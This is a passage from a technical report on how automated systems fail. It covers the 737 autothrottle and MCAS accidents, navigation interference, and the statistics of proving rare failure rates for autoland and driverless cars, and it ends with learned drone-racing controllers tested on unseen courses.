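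The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter. It would switch to the right one only if the left one signalled a fault, and on this flight the left altimeter marked its false readings as valid. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which used the correct height from the right altimeter. The autothrottle therefore acted as if the aircraft was landing while the autopilot was still flying the approach.

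| Time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 10:24:09 and 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | about 168 knots | Crew starts the descent; autothrottle closes the throttles |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | Aircraft reaches the glideslope |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 knots | Crew selects landing flaps |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed starts to fall below the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 knots | Stall warning |
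| 10:25:56 | about 350 ft | already stalled | Pilot selects full thrust |

The fault was hard to notice at first because the crew would have expected idle thrust on this approach. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft onto the localiser 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, where at 2,000 feet it was about 170 feet above the glideslope, so the crew had to lose both height and speed. The Board put the time from leaving 2,000 feet to the stall warning at 100 seconds, with the throttles at idle for nearly all of it. It found nothing abnormal about the loss of speed in the first 75 seconds.

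After that the aircraft needed thrust to stay on the glideslope. Without it, the autopilot could hold the path only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. The aircraft had lost about half a knot per second between 1,300 and 900 feet, but below 750 feet it lost about one and a half knots per second.

"RETARD" had been on both pilots' displays since the throttles closed, and the box around the airspeed turned amber and flashed nine seconds before the stall warning. None of the three pilots reacted to either. They were still working through the landing checklist, although the airline required a go-around if an aircraft was not ready to land by 1,000 feet in such weather. The captain was also instructing the first officer, who was new to the 737. The third pilot, who was there to watch for mistakes, was passing a message to the cabin crew.

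When the stall warning came, the throttles moved forward almost at once, probably because the first officer pushed them. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled the throttles back to idle. The crew disconnected it three seconds after the warning but did not select full thrust for another six. By then the wing had stalled. Boeing's test data suggested that recovery from a full stall would take 500 to 800 feet of altitude, more than the aircraft had left.

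Simulations showed that the pilots could still have recovered after the warning. If they had disconnected the autopilot immediately and kept the nose low enough to avoid a stall, they could have waited up to nine seconds to apply thrust without hitting the ground. The captain had last practised this recovery about thirteen years earlier, when he qualified on the 737. European rules did not require regular practice, partly because normal procedures were supposed to keep crews out of such situations.

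### What people knew before the accident

During the descent, a landing gear warning sounded several times because the false reading made the aircraft appear close to the ground with its wheels up. The captain remarked on the radio altimeter. But the pilots' manuals did not include the fact that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter, and the documents suggested that the right altimeter mattered when the right autopilot was engaged.

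According to the Dutch Safety Board, this arrangement was left over from the original 737, which gave priority to the captain's instruments. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* links its continued use to "grandfather rights", under which the FAA let Boeing keep old designs in a much-updated aircraft without meeting all the newer standards.

The altimeter fault was not new. Recorded data showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights by the same aircraft over ten months, and pilots reported only a few of them. Two days before the accident, the left altimeter showed a negative height at about 500 feet as the aircraft approached Heathrow, and the autothrottle closed the throttles. The crew disconnected the autothrottle after four seconds and landed safely. The next day, on an approach to Damascus, the autothrottle stayed in landing mode for 94 seconds, and the speed fell 16 knots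 below the selected value before the crew intervened at about 1,400 feet. When they switched the autothrottle back on, the same thing happened. Neither crew reported the fault, because it did not recur on the ground or on the return flight.

The throttles were closed for about as long at Damascus as at Amsterdam, but the Damascus crew acted some 900 feet higher. The Dutch Safety Board also learned of four similar events on other 737s later in 2009. In each, the pilots took over the throttles within ten seconds, and the speed never fell more than 4 knots below the selected value.

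Boeing's safety review board had considered the same failure in 2004, when it examined two approaches on which a negative height reading had put the autothrottle into landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing concluded there was no safety problem, because it thought the fault was unlikely below 500 feet and expected pilots to notice in time. That year it also told airlines not to use the associated autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was broken before departure, but it gave no such instruction for an altimeter that failed in flight.

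Pilots usually noticed in time, so Boeing's judgement was right about most of the known events. However, Boeing treated the crew's attention as a dependable safeguard without allowing for an approach on which idle thrust would look normal and the crew would be busy. Neither condition was unusual, and more than half of approaches to that Amsterdam runway used the same kind of short turn onto the localiser.

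Boeing later found a partial remedy. From 2006, new 737s had autothrottle software that compared the two altimeters and blocked the landing mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had another manufacturer's autothrottle and could not use the new software. Tests after the accident showed that the software did not always prevent the mode from engaging.

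### The 737 MAX: a function with a wider job

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, the engine casings add lift that pushes the nose up and makes the control column too easy to pull back. Certification rules require the column to get steadily harder to pull back as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing therefore added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically turns the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

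Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. The company extended it to low-speed flight in 2016, after flight tests showed a similar weakness near the stall.

| | First design | Extended design |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | High-speed turns | Also at low speed near a stall |
| What triggers it | High angle of attack together with high acceleration in the turn | High angle of attack |
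| Largest stabiliser movement per activation | About 0.6 degrees | About 2.5 degrees at low speed |
| Angle-of-attack sensors it uses at a time | One | One |

Each change had an engineering reason. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further. MCAS could no longer require high acceleration, because an aircraft can approach a stall slowly, without the acceleration of a tight turn. But that requirement had also protected the first design against a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, because a false angle alone would not have triggered MCAS in level flight. In the extended design, one faulty sensor could trigger it, and each activation could move the stabiliser four times as far. Pilots could stop the movement with a trim switch on the control column, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

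Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing a sensor failure that might trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a false angle-of-attack reading also produces.

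The FAA has said the extension did not trigger another safety assessment because the agency considered high-speed flight the more critical case. A 2019 review by American and foreign aviation authorities concluded that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the documents submitted to the FAA. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the extension, but key certification engineers did not.

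On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. In response, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric stabiliser trim and reached Jakarta, but their written report left out important details, including the continuous stall warning. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

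Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially. It acts only once for each period of high angle of attack, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes restore limits that the extension had removed and add the sensor comparison that both earlier designs lacked.

### Interference with navigation and altimeters

At Munich, a passing aircraft accidentally disturbed a radio signal. People can also interfere with satellite navigation deliberately, either by jamming, which drowns out the signal, or by spoofing, which imitates it. The International Air Transport Association said in 2025 that airliners had lost GPS signals 220% more often in 2024 than in 2021.

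Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because interference had made GPS unusable and the available approach depended on it. The aircraft did not follow false guidance towards the ground. The airline then suspended the route for a month while the airport arranged an approach that did not need GPS.

Spoofing is closer to what happened at Munich, because the receiver may accept a wrong position as good. Two GPS receivers on the same aircraft can both accept it, so agreement between them does not show that the position is right. An ordinary automatic landing does not need GPS to find the runway, but systems that warn of high ground use GPS positions, and spoofing has caused them to give false alarms. A crew that has learned to ignore these alarms has lost some protection against flying into high ground.

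The concern about radio altimeters comes mainly from 5G mobile networks, which in the United States use frequencies near the altimeters' own. In December 2021 the FAA prohibited automatic landings and some other operations at airports where it thought 5G signals might interfere, except for aircraft whose altimeters it had accepted as resistant to the interference. A further order covered the Boeing 787, because interference might prevent its engines and brakes from switching to landing mode after touchdown and leave it unable to stop on the runway. This would be the reverse of the Amsterdam failure, since the aircraft would be on the ground while its systems operated as if it were still in the air.

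The FAA based these restrictions on tests and analysis, not on an accident. They are evidence of a credible way for automation to fail, but not of how often it does. Airlines have since fitted many aircraft with filters or with altimeters that better resist interference, so the risk identified in 2021 does not apply to the present fleet as a whole.

### Four types of failure

These cases suggest four types of failure, which need different remedies. The first is corrupted guidance, as at Munich, where the false signal reached every receiver. More receivers of the same kind would not have helped, but an independent measurement might have. For example, inertial sensors could have shown the aircraft moving away from its earlier path while the localiser indicated a correction towards the centreline.

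A single bad sensor is easier to detect, since a second one will usually disagree with it. After a fault, the 737's autothrottle and MCAS could have switched themselves off and alerted the pilots, whereas the Trident's autopilot had to keep working in fog. Two sensors would therefore have been enough for either 737 function, provided the pilots could fly without it.

At Amsterdam the bad sensor mattered so much because it activated the landing mode in the wrong phase of flight. Closing the throttles is correct at 20 feet but dangerous at 700. A test of the landing mode on its own would have found it working properly. It would be better to check whether other evidence, such as the second altimeter or the aircraft's pressure altitude, also places the aircraft near the runway. The disabled go-around at Munich is a milder example. The aircraft really was on the ground, but the pilots wanted to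 take off again and did not know that touchdown had changed what the button did.

The fourth type, extending a function's authority without a new hazard analysis, arises during design. Designers extended MCAS to new flying conditions, gave it a weaker trigger and increased its control over the tail, but its safety case still relied on earlier judgements about how pilots would respond. A good record at high speed would have been poor evidence about its use at low speed, because a false reading could have a far greater effect there. The same caution applies to any automatic function given a wider task, even when most of its software stays the same.

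Accident investigations can establish that these failures are possible but not how often they occur, because investigators choose cases that ended badly. For example, Boeing's records for 1999 to 2008 contain seven reports of the 737's landing mode engaging because the altimeter gave a false height, in about 44 million flight hours, or roughly one every 6 million hours. Yet the recorder on the Turkish Airlines aircraft held just 25 hours of data, covering ten flights, and the mode had engaged wrongly on three of them.

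Neither rate is right for the whole fleet. The first is too low because crews often did not report the fault, and the second comes from an aircraft that investigators examined because it had crashed. The rate also depends on which hours are counted. The landing mode can engage wrongly only during the approach, so the Dutch Safety Board suggested calculating such risks over the time when the failure can do harm. If that time were three minutes of a three-hour flight, the rate per hour of exposure would be 60 times the rate per flight hour.

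Even the number of automatic landings on unprotected beams at Munich is unknown. The BFU found that crews were making them without telling air traffic control, so controllers had no record of how many had ended safely.

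## How much testing a claim about wider operation needs

Accident investigations cannot establish how often a failure occurs. An alternative is to run the system many times and count the failures, but if failures are rare, the count will probably be zero. It is then hard to work out how much a run of successes proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

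(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a hundred clean landings, the usual size of an autoland flight-test programme, show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. That is a weak result, because a system that crashed on average once in a hundred landings would still have a 37% chance of completing the programme without a crash. Showing a rate below one in a million by trial alone takes about three million clean landings, or about 4.7 million landings if one of them fails. Even if all of the Trident fleet's 50,000 automatic landings had been clean, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 17,000.

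The 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the bound would fail at least once in 95% or more of such test programmes. It is not the probability that a system which passed is better than the bound, because that also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing.

### Failure rates too low to test

For flight-control software, regulators and engineers often want a catastrophic failure rate below one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

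In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Software that just met it would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, which is more than a million years for a single copy. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure, and a good estimate would need more than one.

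They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Engineers remove these early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

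Their own result is easy to remember. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for *t* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is:

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

After *t* hours without failure, the chance of another *t* failure-free hours is therefore one half. An observer who wants an even chance that a system will run for a billion hours without failure must first see it run for a billion hours without failure.

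The best-known calculation for cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

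That is the easiest version of the task, because it assumes a perfect record and requires only a bound. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, also calculated the distances for harder claims and more common events.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
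| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance that the test detects this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Detecting a smaller difference requires more test miles. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. By then the comparison might be out of date, since the rate for human drivers fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

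The number of years in these calculations depends on the size of the fleet. A company with thousands of cars could cover 275 million miles much sooner, but it would have to put those cars on the road before it had the evidence those miles are meant to provide.

### Why a bounded task can get by with 100 flights

The manufacturer of an autoland system simulates three million landings and flies about 100 real ones to check the simulation. This works because engineers can list the things that affect a landing, such as wind, weight and errors in the guidance beam, and can find out from records how often each value occurs. An aircraft's motion also changes fairly smoothly with these variables, so landings in winds of 15 and 25 knots are good evidence about a landing in 20.

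Besides a pass or fail, each flight produces a record of height, speed and position throughout the approach. The predictions of a simulation that modelled wind badly would soon differ from that record. So although the hundred flights are weak evidence about the failure rate, they can be strong evidence about the simulation's accuracy. Kalra and Paddock similarly note that engineers can test an airbag in a laboratory because they can define and recreate the conditions in which it has to work, which they cannot do for driving on public roads.

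The method depends on the list being complete. Littlewood and Strigini recommended a cautious way to allow for a wrong assumption, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption does. Applied to a list of conditions, this gives:

overall failure rate ≤ failure rate on the list + share of operations off the list

A manufacturer that uses this bound to claim one failure in a million landings must show that fewer than one landing in a million involves something not on the list. By the rule of three, showing this could take three million landings. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs another reason to believe that the list is complete or that the system can handle what is missing from it.

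Airports can provide much of that reason by controlling the surroundings. In fog, for instance, they keep other aircraft away from the localiser beam, and the Munich accident happened when that protection was absent. A city cannot control its streets in the same way, so a driverless car's list would have to cover everything that might appear in them.

Littlewood and Strigini noted that a small change in a program's input can cause a large change in its output. Tests at 15 and 25 knots may therefore not reveal a programming error that appears only at 20, even though the aircraft behaves much the same at all three speeds.

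### One new condition

The effect of a missing condition follows from the earlier formula, which adds up each condition's share of operations times its failure rate. Suppose a system fails once in a million operations in its familiar conditions. It then moves to a place where 1% of operations involve a new condition, in which it fails once in a thousand:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

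The overall failure rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the old rate. About 91% of the failures now come from the 1% of operations in the new condition, although the system succeeds in 99.9% of those operations.

In ordinary use, it would take about 270,000 operations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If engineers knew about the condition, they could test it directly and have the same chance after about 3,000 trials. Choosing difficult scenarios can therefore save a great deal of testing, but only for scenarios somebody has thought of.

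A condition can be much rarer than this and still account for most of the risk. If the system fails half the time in a situation that arises once in 100,000 operations, that situation adds 5 failures per million operations, five times the original total. A programme of 10,000 trials would probably not include it.

### Adding what engineers already know

Before engineers put a car on a public road, they analyse its design, test its parts and run simulations. Bayesian methods include this evidence, which the rule of three ignores. The assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results come in.

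A full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which is far more than anyone can justify. When the tests contain few or no failures, arbitrary choices in the prior can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor specify less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to driverless cars. The assessor states how confident they are that the car has met a particular engineering goal, and sets a limit on how good any car could be. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit those statements, the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

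In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining 10% probability to the car being only just worse than a human driver, because testing is least likely to expose a bad car when it is so close to human performance.

The calculation is simple in terms of odds. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and wants 95% confidence, which is 19 to 1. A car 100 times safer than a human would almost certainly drive *n* miles without a death if *n* is in the tens of millions. The bad car would do so with a probability of about e^(−*pn*), where *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Each clean mile therefore raises the odds slightly, and they reach 19 to 1 when:

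*n* ≈ ln(19/9) ÷ (*p* − *p*/100) ≈ 69 million miles

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles to reach 95%, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Most of the case for safety then rests on whatever justified the initial 90%, because the miles add only five percentage points. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, more than the method without a prior requires, and one who starts with 95% needs none, because the prior already equals the target.

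Zhao and colleagues suggested that such confidence could come from a separate safety subsystem that stops the car when the main software goes wrong and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They also assumed that every mile carries the same chance of a fatal event and that miles are independent. Under their method, no amount of incident-free driving can support a claim better than the original engineering goal.

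Deaths during a test can greatly increase the mileage needed to support a safety claim. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars have a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, and 43 deaths occur during the test. Classical statistics would require about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method, starting from 90% confidence, would require about 79 billion.

The method looks more practical for modest claims. If a farm vehicle must fail less than once per 1,000 miles, and the assessor is already 90% confident that it fails no more than once per 10,000, about 830 miles without a failure are enough, whereas the rule of three requires 3,000. Testing may therefore be feasible for a narrow task in a restricted place even if it isn't for general driving.

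### Software updates and new cities

Companies change the software while they test it. An update that fixes a known fault may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the new version for a long time. They reported that in some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

The strictest response is to restart the mile count after each update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the software version that the claim is about. A company that updates its cars every few weeks would then never accumulate 275 million miles on any one version.

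Zhao and colleagues give the old version's miles partial weight, in proportion to the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
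| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update adds testing equal to more than a quarter of the original test. At 80% confidence that the update is no worse, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor has more evidence than before. This is because the assessor had direct 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than the old one. If engineers can justify the original 90% for the new version too, they should use it.

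The same figures apply when a company takes unchanged software to a second city. "No worse" then means that the new streets and weather are no more dangerous than the old ones, and the assessor has to decide how confident to be of that.

Less testing may be enough if a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents and the update leaves it unchanged, because the overall failure rate may then change little. Zhao and colleagues accepted this as a first approximation, but warned that changes to the main software also change the failures the subsystem has to catch.

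### Failures that vehicles share

The formulas so far count each mile or landing as a separate trial, but vehicles in a fleet run the same software, often use the same maps, and may all lose the same satellite signal at once. A thousand cars that each make ten trips a day complete three million trips in 300 days. If none fails, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at one per million trips. But for a fault that would affect every car on the same day, such as a bad map update, the fleet has completed only 300 trials. The bound is then 1% per day, and adding cars does not lower it.

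One way to allow for this is to model the clustering. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to cover two unknowns, the chance that a run fails and the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. This deals with failures that follow one another, but an assessor would still need to know which faults could affect a whole fleet at once.

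A similar problem arises inside a single vehicle when designers use several differently written programs and combine their outputs by voting. As with the Trident's three channels, shared failures would be very rare if the programs failed independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

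Testing also cannot easily show whether very reliable programs fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the programs for 100 years would probably see no shared failure. If they concluded that the programs were independent, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be hundreds of times too low.

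### Shortcuts to the same confidence

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show a driverless car to be safe, and recommended using simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes alongside it. Critics of the mileage argument say that these methods, combined with data on minor incidents and a carefully structured safety case, can replace most of the test driving.

Minor incidents are useful because there are more of them. American drivers had about 70 reported injuries for every death, so testers can estimate a fleet's injury rate roughly 70 times faster than its death rate. But a machine's ratio of injuries to deaths need not match a human's. A car that avoided ordinary low-speed bumps but occasionally failed to detect a lorry at high speed would cause few injuries for each death, so using the human ratio to estimate its death rate from its injuries would give too low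 a figure.

Disengagements, when a test driver takes over, are more common still. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted reliability models to 51 months of disengagements by Waymo, now a driverless taxi operator. They thought the models could help a company plan its testing. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues argued against using the trend as evidence of safety. A falling disengagement rate could mean better software, easier routes or more trusting drivers, and only better software makes the car safer.

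Incident data also need interpretation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and intervenes when it detects danger. If the car brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation, so the simulation's errors carry over into the incident data.

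The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. Some logs record that it failed but not which kind of failure it was. Salako and Muhammad found that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously. Their result is mathematical, not a measurement of any company's cars, but it weakens the case for using large volumes of rough incident data in place of miles driven.

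Simulation has improved the most. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after nearly twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the simulated world was realistic and whether the program that marked each result right or wrong could be trusted.

The formula for conditions also shows how much such a doubt raises the expected failure rate. Suppose that a simulation gives a failure rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it has missed something and the true rate is one in a thousand. The expected rate is again 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Only evidence from outside the simulation can reduce that number, because more simulated runs would all contain the same mistake.

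A safety case is a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it, including tests, design analysis and the way the company works. It can expose gaps that are not visible in a mileage total. Good engineering practice is harder to convert into a failure rate than mileage is. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method had succeeded on ten projects out of ten, an observer with no other information should give the next project an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. Such a record is far from enough to support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a million.

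Safety cases help most when they influence the design. For example, a simple, separate system that can stop the car is easier to verify than the software that drives it. Verifying this system can provide prior confidence in the car's safety, which reduces the amount of road testing needed.

These methods shorten testing, but the time they save depends on assumptions that also need evidence. In December 2025 the safety researcher Koopman called the RAND calculation dated, in an exchange that Ladkin quoted on a mailing list (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). His objection gives the industry little reassurance, because he was referring to later work on why even a good result from such a calculation might not show that the cars were acceptably safe.

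Another option is to deploy before the evidence is complete and limit the harm. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which a company starts with little driving and expands as safe operation accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of the pace. After 10 million clean miles, an observer with no prior opinion can be 95% confident of only about 530,000 more such miles. If every stage had to meet that standard, a fleet would need about 14 stages to double its total mileage. An assessor with good prior evidence could allow larger steps.

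## Whether learned drone controllers can fly courses they have not seen

Cars and airliners take a long time to test because their serious failures are rare. Racing drones crash often enough to give a useful count of failures, a crash usually damages only the drone, and a simulator can run thousands of flights. Researchers can therefore take a controller that beats human champions on one course, test it on dozens of new ones and measure how well it generalises.

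A course is a series of square gates that the drone must fly through in a fixed order. The drones are quadcopters, whose four propellers all push in the same direction, so they have to tilt to speed up, turn or brake. At racing speed, a drone must therefore prepare for each gate well before reaching it.

### How engineers train a racing policy

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions. Swift's policy, the trained function that turns observations into control commands, receives 31 numbers at each step. Fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve locate the corners of the next gate relative to the drone, and four repeat the previous command. The policy outputs the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of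 three axes. Human racing pilots send the same kind of command with their sticks, and a standard flight controller on board converts it into motor speeds.

The policy is a small neural network, which engineers train by reinforcement learning. The network flies a simulated drone, the simulator scores each step, and the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. For Swift, the score was roughly:

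reward = progress towards the next gate + keeping the gate in view − abrupt commands − crashing

Progress is how much closer the drone has moved to the gate since the previous step. Each simulated flight has a limited number of steps, so a faster drone passes more gates and earns more reward. Keeping the gate in view matters because Swift uses the gates to correct its estimate of its own position. A crash brings a fixed penalty and ends the flight, so the drone also loses any reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. With 100 simulated drones flying at once, the main training took 50 minutes on one workstation.

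This reward depends only on how the controller flies the training course, so it does not penalise habits that work there but fail on other courses.

The policy then has to work on a real drone, whose motors, airflow and cameras differ from the simulated ones. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded about 50 seconds of real flight on the race course while motion-capture cameras around the hall measured the drone's true position. The recordings showed how far off the drone's own position estimates were and how its acceleration differed from the simulator's prediction. The team added these errors to the simulator and trained the policy further.

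In simulated tests with realistic forces or realistic sensor errors, policies trained without the measurements could not finish a single lap, and neither could a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path. But the measurements came from one type of drone on one course in one hall, so the correction that made Swift work in reality also fitted it more closely to that course.

### Races against people

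Swift raced three champions in three-lap races on a 75-metre course with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise. Their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's, but carried ballast in place of its computer.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against human pilots: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower.

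Swift had some physical advantages, including an inertial sensor and a reaction time of about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often. The pilots could adapt in ways that Swift could not. They could slow down when they had a clear lead, whereas Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time. They could also cope with changes in lighting that could make Swift's vision fail, and could often keep flying after a crash.

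Swift raced without motion capture, but its engineers had used motion capture to tune it. Later teams tried not to use motion capture at all. *On Your Own* (2025) reported that a drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it. The opponents differed, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the equipment.

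In April 2025 a competition in Abu Dhabi banned all external positioning aids. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, and the course had 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology. It beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called this the first win of its kind in an international competition.

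The published times show that reliability decided these races at least as much as speed did. The Delft drone finished its first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout races was 19.14 seconds. But none of its three human opponents has a recorded finishing time in the races against it, and the drone has none for the final. Two of the other autonomous teams also failed to record a time in their opening races.

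The Delft team trained several policies for the course and found that the faster ones were less robust. The most reliable policy completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, and most of the failures were due to hardware or development problems. Simulation predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the vision system. The drone came third in a race between four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid the others.

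A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next contest in January 2026. He beat a drone from TII Racing, a local team, in a best-of-nine final after the drone made a mistake, according to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026). Kim had memorised the course. TII Racing's fastest lap took 12.032 seconds and the Delft laboratory's took 12.832, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026). The Delft laboratory won the multi-drone race this time, according to MEA Tech Watch's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), so the lack of collision avoidance in 2025 was not a permanent limit.

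The change of winner is weak evidence of whether drones got better or worse relative to people. If races are independent, a drone with a 60% chance of winning each one, which was Swift's win rate, would win three knockout rounds in a row only 22% of the time and lose a best-of-nine final 27% of the time. It could easily win one tournament and lose the next without any change in skill.

Swift and the Delft drone flew policies trained for the course they raced on, and the human pilots had practised too. These races therefore measure performance on a known course. They don't show how the drones or the pilots would perform if the organisers changed the gate positions shortly before a race.

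### Forty unseen courses

Green, Xing and colleagues, working in the Zurich laboratory that built Swift, tested learned controllers on 40 courses absent from training (*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, 2026). Each course had six to eight gates. People designed nine of the courses, and a program generated the other 31. In simulation, each controller attempted each course 25 times from slightly different starting positions. An attempt succeeded if the drone completed at least one lap without crashing.

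The policies flew the new courses zero-shot, with no training or tuning on them. Policies trained on a single course succeeded 0.0% of the time. An earlier generalist, a policy trained on varied courses, succeeded 2.4% of the time, even with its thrust limited to help it generalise. The new generalist succeeded 69.8% of the time when given exact positions and 60.8% when it had to find the gates in a camera image.

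The team also flew the version with exact positions on a real drone through four human-designed courses. Figure8, BigS and Kidney are named after their shapes, while SplitS has two stacked gates, so the drone must dive back through the lower one. The drone flew six laps of each course without a failure.

| Course | Trained on that course (simulated) | Earlier generalist (simulated) | New generalist (simulated) | New generalist (real) |
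|---|---|---|---|---|
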